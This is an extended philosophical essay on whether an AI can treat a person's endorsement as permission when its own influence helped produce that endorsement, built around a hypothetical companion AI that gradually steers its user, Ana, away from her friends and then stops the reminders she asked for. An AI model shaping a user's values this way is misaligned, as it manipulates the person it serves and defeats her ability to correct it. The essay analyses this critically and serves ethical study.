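# AI influence on the desires people endorse, and whether endorsement can then count as permission

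## What is it to endorse a desire, and why make endorsement the test of kindness?

People have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and at the same time wish the craving would go away. The craving is a first-order desire, a desire for something other than one's own desires. The wish is a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have or act on. Computer scientists often call second-order desires "meta-preferences." A person endorses a desire when, after some reflection, they approve of having it or acting on it.

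Whether an advanced AI would care about people at all is disputed, but if engineers build a powerful one that does, what should it give them? One answer is endorsement-based care, in which the AI serves the desires people endorse and treats their endorsement as permission to act. But AI systems also change what people want, and according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing them. If that influence extends to what people endorse, an AI could help produce the endorsement it later treats as permission.

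### Frankfurt's addicts

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), he asked what separates persons from other creatures with minds. Many animals have desires, and some seem to deliberate, but Frankfurt thought that only human beings also evaluate their desires and want to have different ones.

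A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats narcotics addicts and wants to crave the drug because he believes he would treat them better if he knew how the craving felt. He has no wish to take the drug, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he couldn't. He has a second-order desire but lacks what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. Frankfurt reserved the word "will" for the desire that moves someone all the way to action, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. In his view, these volitions are what make someone a person.

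He then imagined three addicts with the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win, but it never does. Frankfurt held that this man can meaningfully describe the force that moves him as something other than his own, even though he is literally acting on a desire he has.

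The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires prevails, though he may have the same conflicting desires and may reason cleverly about how to get the drug. Frankfurt's word "wanton" covers animals, very young children and perhaps some adults.

Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would try to revive it. His will is not free, since the craving would make him take the drug whatever he thought of it. Yet Frankfurt concluded that he takes the drug freely, because he has made the desire his own by wanting it to move him.

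An observer could not tell the three addicts apart by watching them take the drug. They differ in their attitude to the craving, and endorsement-based care depends on that attitude. An AI practicing such care would help the unwilling addict quit and would not interfere with the willing one. The wanton has no such attitude, so the AI would need some other guide for him, as it would for small children and for adults on any matter where they have never formed a view.

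Frankfurt required very little of second-order volitions. He wrote in a footnote that a person may form them capriciously and irresponsibly, and that they need not express a moral judgment. Endorsement requires slightly more, because it involves some reflection, but what counts as reflection still has to be settled. Frankfurt also cared little about where the volitions come from. In another footnote, he supposed that someone had deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and he allowed that both the addict and the man who addicted him might be fully responsible for the drug-taking. That judgment concerns blame, and it leaves open whether the man who caused the addiction may treat the addict's contentment as permission to keep supplying him. Watson was already uneasy about this when he introduced the essay, suggesting that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have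 second-order volitions that work perfectly well.

### Three things kindness could serve

An AI trying to be kind to people on their own terms could serve their present wants, the desires they endorse, or their idealized preferences. Idealized preferences are what people would want under better conditions, such as having full information and time to think clearly.

Social media feeds already serve people's present wants, roughly speaking. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies Frankfurt's hierarchy to the algorithms that choose what users see next, which rank posts largely by predicted behaviour. In one simplified formula that Brown reproduces, a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like, and expected viewing time counts too. He argues that such signals are a poor guide to what people endorse. If he scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds, the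 algorithm records only how long he stopped, not why. He may enjoy videos of that sort, or this one may have caught his eye although he thinks the whole genre a waste of time, or his spouse may have been talking to him.

Brown cites an experiment that gives some evidence of how wide the gap can be. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) let people set limits on their phones that they could not easily override. With no reward for doing so, 78 percent of participants set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. It is hard to see why so many people would lock themselves out of something they wanted in the moment unless they wished that desire had less influence on them, though a phone limit is only indirect evidence of second-order desires.

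Idealized preferences lie at the opposite end. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. An AI on this plan would predict what people would want, in the wording that LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition* page preserves, "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act on the wishes that converge across humanity. The conditions listed in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* are steep. People would know everything the AI knew, would think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and would know themselves perfectly, with better self-control. (The phrase about the people we wished we were brings second-order desires in by a side door, so this standard doesn't float entirely free of endorsement.)

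Nobody can ask that improved humanity what it wants, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds it far from clear how anyone would put the idea into practice. The paper regards a more modest version, in which an AI estimates what one person would want with better information, as only a partial solution, because some changes of value involve no gain in information. A person who takes up a new way of life may end up with different values that are no better informed than the old ones, which leaves it unclear which set the AI should serve.

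Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, raise a different difficulty. A preference for deciding with full information, no pressure and plenty of time to think is itself a meta-preference, and not everyone need share it, so those conditions are not neutral. Some people may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. An AI that looked instead to what they would want once they had calmed down would be overruling their own view of which preferences count.

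Endorsed desires give an AI a reason to side with the unwilling addict against his craving, which his present wants don't clearly give. They also belong to an actual person, who can correct the AI if it has misjudged what he endorses.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano relied on this second advantage in a discussion under *cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano argued that most people who tried to help a weaker creature would consult it, and would try something else if it hated the plan. He didn't think they would need to go as far as extrapolated volition to avoid doing something the creature considered as bad as death. Soares was less sure. He wrote that when people get power before wisdom, it is easy to wreck them while simply fulfilling their preferences; teenagers, for instance, might commit permanently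 to a foolish philosophy. That worry applies to endorsed desires as well as passing wants, since a teenager can sincerely endorse a foolish philosophy. Christiano's claim still holds, but only because it is modest. Consulting people should prevent the outcomes they would most strongly reject, though it protects them less well from harms they have learned to like.

Franklin and colleagues note that people asked about their preferences may not report them honestly, and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. They also caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. For example, someone who vaguely wishes he cared less about football has not asked anyone to take it away from him. Some endorsements also do not exist until somebody asks. Brown imagines a frustrated lawyer who starts to reflect on her career only when a colleague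 asks whether she always saw herself in it, and who through that reflection comes to endorse a desire to paint. The colleague presumably did her a favour, but he also influenced what she now endorses just by asking.

### Ana and her companion

Suppose Ana spends her evenings with an AI companion. She enjoys them, but she wishes she wanted her friends' company more. She has told the AI this, so every few days it prompts her to call one of them. This is how defenders of endorsement-based care would hope it works, because the AI supports the desire Ana endorses, for her friends' company, over her present desire for the companion's.

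After months of talk, Ana comes to endorse her preference for the companion. The AI stops prompting her to call her friends and cites her endorsement as the reason.

Over those months, the AI could have influenced what she wants, which wants she endorses, or what she counts as good reflection, and these would have quite different consequences.

Perhaps the companion became better company, quicker with a joke and available at any hour, and Ana's desire for it grew. If only that desire had changed, she would resemble the unwilling addict, spending more and more evenings in a way she wished she didn't want to. Endorsement-based care would still protect her, and if anything, the AI would have grounds to prompt her more often.

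Ana loses that protection if the AI influences which desires she endorses. Suppose the conversation kept returning to how tiring her friends are and how much of her wish to see them was only guilt, and Ana stopped wishing she were different. She would then be closer to the willing addict, even if her first-order desires hadn't changed. Following the same standard that led it to prompt her in spring, the AI would leave her alone in autumn.

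Ana's idea of good reflection, which she uses to decide what to endorse, can also change. She used to settle questions like this by taking a weekend away from her phone or talking to her sister. Suppose she comes to believe that she thinks most clearly late at night with the companion, and that her sister is too jealous of it to be fair. Each later endorsement will then seem well considered to her because it meets her new standard. Franklin and colleagues call attitudes of this kind "preference-change preferences", meaning preferences about how one's preferences form. Relying on idealized preferences would not protect Ana from this influence either. If the AI worked out what she would want after reflecting well, and took its idea of reflecting well from her, its answer would change as her idea did.

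AI-guided reflection is already a research method. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes dialogues in which a language model helps users clarify their values so that an AI system can act on them. Such dialogues may well help people say what they mean, but they also involve an AI while people are still making up their minds.

The AI in Ana's story need not have lied or planned anything. Her friends may really be poor company, in which case the months of talk helped her see something true, but her endorsement would sound the same if they were not.

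A formal test can have the same blind spot. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) warns that a system which satisfies the preferences people express may have gained their compliance by shaping what they want. Yet one of its safeguards, reflective endorsement, relies on the person's verdict at the end of the interaction. The quantity D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied someone with preferences θ_T, the ones the person holds at the final moment T, would be on looking back over τ, the whole course of events. The AI passes if D stays within a set tolerance. Ana in autumn is not dissatisfied, so D is low and the AI passes, whether her new preferences came from insight or from steady pressure. *Constructive Alignment* also calls for bounds on manipulation, and in a case like Ana's nearly all the protection would have to come from those bounds.

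*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts satisfying an induced preference with the flourishing that goes with an informed, reflectively endorsed and revisable commitment. Ana's preference is hard to place in this contrast because it may be both induced by an AI and reflectively endorsed. If it is, the requirement of endorsement can't reveal anything wrong with it, though the requirements that a commitment be informed and revisable might.

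### The problem in steps

1. Under endorsement-based care, a person's endorsement of a desire gives the AI permission to serve that desire.
2. What a person endorses can change, and conversation with an AI is one of the things that can change it.
3. An AI can therefore help to cause an endorsement and afterwards rely on it. This is a shaped endorsement. Ana's is one if the months of talk contributed to it.
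4. A shaped endorsement meets the condition in step 1 as well as any other does, because that condition concerns only whether the person endorses the desire, and not how they came to.
5. If the permission has no support independent of the influence that produced the endorsement, it is circular permission. The AI may stop prompting Ana because she approves, and she approves because of what the AI did earlier.
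6. Asking Ana whether she also approves of the way her mind changed adds little if the AI has shaped what she counts as good reflection.
7. Endorsement-based care therefore needs either a way to tell when a shaped endorsement has support of its own, or a reason why it can do without any.

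## Can an endorsement count as permission if the one relying on it caused it?

Philosophers were arguing about cases like Ana's in the 1970s, though the influence usually came from a parent. Parents restrict what their children do, and often expect the children to see the point one day. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin treated that expectation as a moral limit on what parents may do. He described parental restriction as a wager that the child will later recognize that it was wise. He called this later approval "future-oriented consent", meaning what the child will come to welcome rather than what he welcomes now.

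A parent who counts on a child's later approval also shapes the person who will decide whether to give it. A father who makes his daughter practise the piano will probably spend the same years teaching her to admire people who play well. If she thanks him when she is thirty, it is unclear how far her gratitude shows that he was right to make her practise.

### Consent after the fact

Dworkin didn't build much on the idea. For adults, he relied on hypothetical agreement, asking which restrictions fully rational people would accept as insurance against their own weaknesses. Rosemary Carter built a theory on the consent people actually give, in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977). Her critic Van De Veer reproduces her conditions in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979). A person can consent explicitly before or after someone interferes with her. It is also enough if, afterwards, she is disposed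 to consent when asked or given a relevant piece of information. Philosophers call consent that comes after the act it would permit "subsequent consent."

Carter had already made an exception in her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), where she held that consent is not sufficient if someone gains it by "warping" the subject's preferences, or if it results from missing information or a logical error. The exception is plainly needed, but hard to apply to the piano lessons, because the father changed his daughter's preferences in a way most people wouldn't call warping.

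Other objections did not concern warping. Van De Veer argued that someone who can give up a right keeps it until she does so, and he found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could cancel a right she had held earlier. Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, doubted that Gerald Dworkin's wager concerns consent at all. He imagined that his wife leaves him, he is heartbroken, and he then marries someone he loves more. He might come to think that his first wife did him a favour, but she still couldn't claim, when they divided their property, that he had consented to her leaving.

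Husak also thinks the child's later opinion is irrelevant. His example is Billy, a four-year-old whose father withholds ice cream until he eats his vegetables. Husak argues that the father is justified because the interference is slight, health is valuable, the method will probably work, Billy can't yet judge the matter well, and parents have a special duty to look after their children. These reasons still apply if Billy grows up stubborn and resents it, or if a bus kills him before he forms a view. Pope (2005) argues similarly in *Monstrous Impersonation* that very few arguments that use people's consent to justify overriding their choices are coherent, and that even those ultimately depend on the benefit to the person.

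If Husak and Pope are right, it hardly matters who caused the later approval, because the approval never justified the act. The designers of an AI could say the same about its actions, but they would have to give up endorsement-based care. The AI would be acting on its own judgement of what is good for Ana, which consulting her endorsements was meant to avoid.

### Brainwashing, before and after

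In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) defends subsequent consent against each objection in the same way, by showing that prior consent has the same supposed fault. Since nobody concludes that prior consent is therefore worthless, he thinks nobody should conclude that subsequent consent is.

He starts by separating consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws Chwang's bag into a river, and neither knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. Chwang can be glad that things turned out this way and still demand payment for his soaked belongings. He takes consent to be the attitude of not minding what someone does, to the point of giving up any claim to compensation. People can take that attitude before or after an act, so he sees nothing mysterious in consenting afterward.

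A harder case is a mad scientist who accosts bystanders, does various things to them, and then brainwashes them into consenting. If consent given afterwards can make an act permissible, it seems to make his acts permissible too.

Chwang first treats the bystanders as people who have changed their minds. Tziporah Kasachkoff, another critic of subsequent consent, had asked how to treat someone who becomes grateful for an interference and later regrets it, and whether there is any limit on how often he may reconsider. Chwang replies that people also waver before an act. Someone might say no while sober and then yes while drunk, just before the act, and the second answer doesn't prevail just because it is more recent. Any theory of consent therefore needs a way to decide which of a person's opinions counts most, and a decent one will give more weight to what the bystanders thought before the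 scientist intervened.

Chwang admits that this reply doesn't work for people who never held an earlier opinion. Members of a cult may raise their children under strict rules and also teach them the values that make the rules look right. The children grow up to approve of the rules without ever having objected to them. Ordinary parents do much the same, though, and Chwang is sure that they aren't cheating. He looks for the difference in the causal route from the act to the consent. Brainwashing is a bad route because it bypasses the person's rational faculties. Physically stopping a pedestrian from walking onto an unsafe bridge leaves those faculties alone, so he can use them afterwards to decide whether he minds.

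If the scientist brainwashed people on Monday into agreeing to what he did on Tuesday, their consent would be equally worthless, even though it came first. Chwang concludes that the fault lies in how the consent came about, not in its timing.

Chwang's conclusion matters for Ana because her endorsement comes after the months of talk that helped to produce it, but before the evenings on which the companion relies on it. If brainwashed consent were defective only because it comes too late, the companion's makers could reply that from autumn onwards they have her consent in advance. On Chwang's view, having it in advance wouldn't help them if the way it was produced was bad.

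Chwang leaves it "nebulous" which routes are bad, apart from the clear cases, and later theories of autonomy try to supply an answer. The clear cases don't settle much about Ana, because nobody bypassed her rational faculties. She listened, thought about her friends and drew a conclusion. The pedestrian case isn't much of a guide either. Grabbing his arm didn't change how he judges things, whereas Ana would be consenting to the companion's talk, and that same talk formed her opinion of it.

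Simply preferring Ana's earlier opinion isn't safe either. What she thought in spring deserves more weight if the companion wore her down, and less if it helped her notice something true. We can apply the rule of trusting the opinion from before the brainwashing only after somebody has established that there was brainwashing. And some people, such as a child who had grown up with such a companion, would have no earlier view to go back to.

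Van De Veer had objected that lightning might kill a person before she consented. Chwang considers, without committing himself to it, the reply that a reasonable expectation of consent licenses the act, whether or not the consent ever arrives. This would cover the rescuer at the bridge, but also the mad scientist, who can reasonably expect consent because he is about to cause it. Chwang can still exclude the scientist because of how the consent comes about. But the more control anyone has over another person's later opinion, the more accurately they can predict it. So if an AI helps cause people's approval, a good record of predicting that approval is no sign that it has treated them well.

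Sun (2025) thinks in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* that subsequent consent fails even when nobody has tampered with it. She imagines a surgeon who repairs a patient's broken nose and adds cosmetic work that the patient had clearly refused. The patient wakes up and loves his new nose, but Sun holds that the surgeon still seriously wronged him. Chwang could answer that loving the nose is different from not minding what the surgeon did, so Sun changes the example. The patient now wakes up upset, and over some years his anger fades until he no longer minds. By Chwang's standard he has then consented, and Sun finds it implausible that the surgeon therefore did nothing wrong.

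Sun writes about high-stakes consent to what other people do to our bodies, and less is at stake in Ana's evenings. Still, the surgeon only predicted his patient's opinion, and he would hardly have a better defence if he had also influenced it.

### When power produces acceptance

Bernard Williams considered this problem in politics, where people may accept a state's justification of its power because the state taught them to. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, examines Williams's critical theory principle, which holds that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance, through coercion or otherwise.

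In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams imagined disadvantaged people asking why they believe the system is just. They believe it because their instructors taught them so, and they trust the instructors because the instructors' authority comes from a just system. If these people look for an independent way to assess the instructors and can't find one, they have no reason to go on accepting what they learned. Circular permission has the same structure, with the AI in the place of the instructors.

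But Williams was writing about coercive power, and the companion has none, because Ana can delete it. Whether his principle extends to mere persuasion depends on what he thought was wrong with the acceptance.

Aytac's criticism helps here, though he asks whether the principle correctly detects domination by a state. He imagines a ruler who discriminates against a group of outsiders. The discrimination gives everyone else, the insiders, a sense of shared identity with her, so they accept her claim to rule. Her power produced their acceptance, so it doesn't count under Williams's principle. But she didn't coerce them. Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who starts going out later at night because a police officer has arrested an aggressor. The arrest influences her, and may even make her careless, but it would be strange to say the officer had coerced her.

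He would therefore add a condition. Acceptance would fail to count only if the power alone created it and the ruler exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is in question. This still covers indoctrination in compulsory schools and manipulation by a state that censors the press, since censorship rests on force and lets the rulers know things that subjects can't find out.

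Ana's companion seems to fall outside the revised principle because its conversation with her isn't backed by force. A companion that hid messages from her friends would look more like the censor, but it still wouldn't have the police behind it. Someone who cares only about domination could end the inquiry here.

Yet Aytac accepts that there is a fault in how the insiders form their belief, because they have no independent standard for checking the ruler's claims. He reads Williams's principle as epistemic, meaning that it concerns this kind of fault, and objects only that such a fault doesn't always amount to domination. The fault is still a problem for endorsement-based care, because the AI is supposed to learn from Ana's approval whether it is treating her well. It can't learn that if its own influence is the only source of her approval, even if nobody forced her.

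The principle does extend to persuasion, but Williams's 2002 version concerns a person who discovers that she accepts a claim only because somebody's power caused her to accept it. Persuasion usually involves reasons, which people can often check for themselves. Suppose the companion remarked that one of Ana's friends was always cancelling, and Ana looked through her messages and found six cancellations since March. Her opinion of that friend would no longer depend on the companion, even though she would never have looked without the remark. Other beliefs are harder to check. Suppose the companion has often suggested that her friends drain her, and she now notices how tired she is on the way home from seeing them. She may be observing something real, or she may be tired because she expects to be.

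### Can a manipulated endorsement do someone good?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) connected endorsement to benefit as well as to permission. In *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990) and *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), he argued that nothing makes a person's life better unless the person endorses it, a claim philosophers call the endorsement constraint. On this view, if a state forces an unbeliever to pray and he never comes to see any value in prayer, the praying adds nothing to his life.

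The state might try to get round the constraint by making a person endorse the change it imposes on him. Ronald Dworkin ruled this out by requiring that the endorsement be genuine, and he didn't count endorsement produced by hypnosis, brainwashing or fear. More generally, he thought we don't improve someone's life through a change he endorses if our methods reduced his ability to reflect on the merits of that change. He did allow for parents making their children practise music, because the children will very likely agree later that it did them good, and those who never agree have lost little.

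On this view, an AI that wore down Ana's judgement until she approved of her evenings would not have helped her at all, which is a harsher verdict than saying it helped her without permission. But Ronald Dworkin's requirement, like Chwang's, depends on what the influence did to the person's ability to judge, so neither gives much guidance about a companion that leaves Ana's judgement intact but shows her one-sided material for months.

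The constraint is doubtful in any case. A gifted teacher with depression may be convinced that her work is worthless, but it is hard to believe that her years of teaching add nothing to her life until she changes her mind. A defender could exempt mistakes like hers, but each exemption makes the constraint rule out less paternalism, and ruling out paternalism was a large part of its purpose.

It also gives strange results when people change their minds. Suppose a man is proud of his career for thirty years and disowns it at sixty. If his last opinion decides the matter, those thirty years no longer count as a benefit to him, and whoever influences him at the end has great power over how well his whole life went. But his considered regret counts for nothing if what matters is his opinion at the time. Ronald Dworkin's main argument was that a good life needs integrity, a fit between how people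 live and what they believe to be valuable. Perhaps it does, but other goods might sometimes outweigh integrity, and interfering with people doesn't necessarily destroy it.

Someone who rejects the constraint can still accept his observation that a sincere conversion may not be genuine. Ana's approval is certainly sincere, but it may still not be genuine.

### Wants that producers create

Economists had a version of this dispute about advertising. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that satisfying people's wants cannot justify ever greater production if producers create those wants through advertising and salesmanship. He imagined a man whom demons assail each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. There would be every reason to supply him with the goods if the demons came on their own, but if he had cultivated them himself, he might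 ask whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. A company that cited Ana's long evenings as proof of its companion's value would be open to the same objection.

Friedrich Hayek replied in "The Non Sequitur of the 'Dependence Effect'" (1961). He agreed that most wants aren't innate. He thought that, beyond food, shelter and sex, people learn what to want largely by seeing what others have and enjoy. But he denied that this makes the wants unimportant. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody wrote them, he argued, but it would be absurd to conclude that literature has no value because writers created the taste for it. He added that no single producer determines what people want, because each is one influence among many, including other producers trying to make their own goods attractive.

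Hayek's example of literature shows that a want can matter even when its supplier helped to cause it. The same is true of endorsements. Most people learned what to approve of from somebody else, so if outside influence voided endorsements, an AI would have hardly any left to serve.

His point about competition is more useful for judging particular cases. A novelist may have taught her readers to like her sort of book, but they also read other authors and talk to friends who can't stand her work, so their continued enthusiasm is some evidence that the books are good. Ana's companion has less competition, because by autumn it supplies most of her evening conversation and has partly displaced the people who used to argue with her.

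### What Ana's approval can support

These arguments support the view that causing an endorsement does not void it, but that an endorsement shaped in this way cannot be the only evidence that the shaping was acceptable.

Ana's approval, however sincere, is evidence that the companion's talk was good for her only if she would have been more likely to approve of good talk than of bad. Suppose the chances that the talk was good look even before she approves. With ordinary advice from a friend, she might approve 80 percent of the time if the advice was good and 30 percent if it was bad. Her approval would then raise the probability that the advice was good from 50 percent to about 73 percent. But if the companion is so persuasive that she would come round 95 percent of the time either way, her approval leaves the probability at 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but approval always loses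 value as evidence when the influencer can secure it whether or not the influence was good.

Others may still have to respect what Ana wants now. Gerald Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who knows what the Sirens' song does to sailors, so he has his men tie him to the mast and tells them to refuse any later order to release him. They can rightly refuse when he begs. Sun describes a variation by the philosopher Tom Dougherty, in which the song of the "Subtle Sirens" leaves listeners sane but leads them, calmly and for good, to give up their old goals and seek a life of listening. Dougherty thinks the crew would then have to untie Odysseus, since they would otherwise be holding a rational man against his will. His new preference binds the crew even though the song caused it, but the Sirens could hardly use it to justify their singing.

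The same holds for Ana. If she tells the companion to stop prompting her to call her friends, it should stop, however she came to want that. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* takes a similar view of the man at the unsafe bridge. Rescuers who don't know that he would refuse consent are justified in pulling him back, even if he condemns them afterward, but once he has, they would be wrong to interfere again. Sun likewise argues for a high standard for giving consent and a low one for withdrawing it, because acting on bad consent can be a serious wrong and holding back usually isn't.

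If Ana never told the companion to stop the reminders, it has a weaker case. It would be inferring that her request from spring had lapsed because she seemed content, when it had helped produce that contentment and could have asked her whether she still wanted the reminders.

Approving of the evenings also doesn't amount to consenting to everything that led up to them. Like Chwang with his bag, Ana could be glad of how things turned out and still mind what the companion did, particularly if she learned how often it had brought up her friends' faults. Her approval doesn't permit it to continue. If the companion's makers want to show that those conversations were acceptable, they need evidence that didn't come from the companion, such as the cancelled plans in Ana's own messages. Her sister might even agree with Ana, if Ana still trusts her enough to ask.

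## What makes a changed endorsement a person's own?

Chwang argued that the problem with brainwashed consent lies in how it was caused, but he didn't settle which causes are bad. Philosophers who study personal autonomy have tried to be more exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy in terms of the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person. Someone can be autonomous in general but not on one matter, like a smoker who runs the rest of her life well but can't control her smoking.

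The rival theories disagree most sharply about people who reach the same state of mind in different ways. Suppose Rosa and Lena both eat meat and have never minded wanting it. Over one winter, Rosa's brother sends her articles, she argues back, they visit a farm together, and by spring she wishes she didn't want bacon. One night, a team of neuroscientists copies Rosa's new values about meat into Lena's brain and erases whatever conflicts with them. Lena wakes up still craving bacon but wishing she didn't. Her desires, her opinion of them, and her arguments for that opinion now match Rosa's.

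Both women have the same endorsement, so an AI that shops for them under endorsement-based care would stop buying bacon for both. Most people would probably hesitate to do this for Lena, and they would hesitate longer if the company that sells the AI had sent the neuroscientists.

### Harmony between the levels

Structural theories look only at how a person's attitudes fit together now, so they treat Rosa and Lena alike. Frankfurt accepted this, and Cyr collects his statements about it in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*. In 1988, Frankfurt wrote that how a person came to identify with a desire is irrelevant to whether she acts freely on it or is responsible for doing so. In 2002, he added that her attitudes must be fairly well integrated with the rest of her mind. He still thought that if a manipulator managed to give someone a whole new character, she would be responsible for what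 she then did. Circumstances outside our control form all of us, and he saw no relevant difference between natural forces and another person's designs.

The integration requirement would rule out a careless change to Lena's desires. If she still loved hunting and despised sentimentality about animals, her new wish would fit badly with those attitudes. But the neuroscientists could solve that by changing those too. The requirement would then reject slight tampering and allow extensive tampering, which is an awkward result. John Christman similarly noted in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that brainwashers could produce a coherent set of desires, or even a coherent life.

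Watson raised a different objection, which applies even when nobody has manipulated a person's desires. In "Free Agency" (1975), he asked why a higher-order desire should have any special authority. Rosa's wish not to want bacon is itself a desire, so adding it to her craving gives her two competing desires without explaining why one is more her own than the other. She might not care which of her second-order desires wins, which would make her a wanton with respect to those desires. Appealing to a third-order desire would only raise the same question about that desire.

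Frankfurt anticipated the objection that each higher-order desire would need a still higher one to endorse it. He replied that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains. Watson found this arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to go any higher.

Watson thought authority came from a person's values, which he distinguished from her desires of any order. He took her values to be roughly the principles and ends that she would, in a cool and honest moment, put forward as defining a good life. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet see nothing to be said for doing it. People usually begin by asking what is worth doing, and their views about which desires they should act on follow from the answer.

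On Watson's account, an AI should find out why Rosa disapproves of her craving, not merely that she does, which is better advice than Frankfurt's. But the account doesn't distinguish Rosa from Lena, because the neuroscientists copied Rosa's values too. Watson also observed that people can't step back from all their values at once, and can disown some only from the standpoint of others. The neuroscientists chose the standpoint from which Lena judges eating meat.

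Watson later accepted consequences of this kind. According to Cyr, he argued in 1999 that anyone who thinks free agency is possible in a deterministic world must accept that super-powerful designers could have produced free agents just by setting the world's starting conditions.

The philosopher Alfred Mele devised cases to make such conclusions hard to accept. In one, which Cyr reproduces, Beth is among the kindest people on Earth and Chuck enjoys killing. Beth became so kind by working to overcome a selfish and somewhat cruel youth, while Chuck deliberately hardened himself against guilt by committing more and more cruel acts. One night, psychologists erase Beth's values and implant Chuck's. She wakes wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she reflects on it and concludes that she finally sees morality for what it is, a system for weaklings. She kills George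 that afternoon, and the psychologists restore her old values while she sleeps.

By Frankfurt's test, Beth is as responsible for killing George as Chuck would be. Mele thinks she isn't responsible at all, because her history differs from Chuck's. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to their responsibility. Cyr proposes that Beth is responsible, but less so than Chuck, because he helped form his own character, while she played no part in forming the character she had when she killed George.

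These are judgements about blame, like Frankfurt's verdict on the man someone else had made an addict. His comparison with natural forces is much weaker when the question is permission. An illness or a shipwreck can change what a person values, but only an agent can later cite her approval as permission, as the neuroscientists could with Lena.

### How the endorsement came about

According to historical theories, whether an endorsement is a person's own depends on what produced it. Gerald Dworkin once held that an autonomous person identifies with her desires with "procedural independence", meaning that other people have not brought about the identification by methods such as manipulation or deception. Lena clearly fails this test, but Rosa passes it if her brother argued honestly.

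Procedural independence needs a list of the influences that undermine it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* names psychological disorder, social conditioning and external manipulation of someone's deliberation as things that can interfere with critical reflection, but leaves it to a full theory to specify which kinds of influence undermine autonomy. Until somebody does that, the condition mostly restates the problem. Dworkin later stopped requiring identification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he came to think that autonomy involves being able to ask whether one identifies with one's desires. Lena can ask that as well as Rosa can, and she will give the same answer.

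Christman tried to avoid drawing up a list by asking the person herself. His three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full, come to this:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not arise under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
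3. Her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Rosa's new desires pass the test because she watched her own mind change and didn't resist. Lena would presumably be horrified to learn about the neuroscientists, so her new desires would fail. The test also allows for people who want their desires formed in unusual ways. Christman argued in *Autonomy and Personal History* that for any process someone says must destroy autonomy, he could imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. A mild example would be a smoker who hires a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust her.

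Lena's horror is hard to interpret, though, because she might say that the neuroscientists committed a crime against her but were right about pigs. Christman recognized this difficulty in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, where he remarked that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his teacher had used on him. He also conceded that conditions about what someone would have done are notoriously unreliable, because irrelevant accidents could affect the person's reaction. Lena, for example, might take the news better if she heard it from a kindly doctor than if she read it in a newspaper.

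### When the influence reaches the standards

A more serious problem arises if, while Lena sleeps, the neuroscientists also leave her believing that the source of a moral insight never matters and that only squeamish people worry about methods. When she learns of the operation, she shrugs and perhaps thanks them. Her beliefs are consistent, she isn't deceiving herself, and she would not have resisted had she known.

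Only Christman's second condition could now exclude her endorsement, and it is not obvious that it does. The neuroscientists haven't inhibited her self-reflection in any ordinary sense. She reflects as long and as lucidly as before, but by a different standard. Counting every implanted standard as an inhibiting factor would require explaining which ways of acquiring a standard are acceptable, which is the original question. The resulting regress is similar to Watson's, but his concerned the authority of higher desires, while this one concerns the history of the standards people use to judge their histories.

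Christman saw this kind of failure in the philosopher Robert Young's proposal that people are autonomous if they still identify with their desires after learning what produced them. He objected that severe enough conditioning might control that identification even then. He added his second and third conditions partly to address such cases, and they probably do exclude drugs, torture and hypnosis. They help less when the pressure is gentle and does not appear to interrupt thought.

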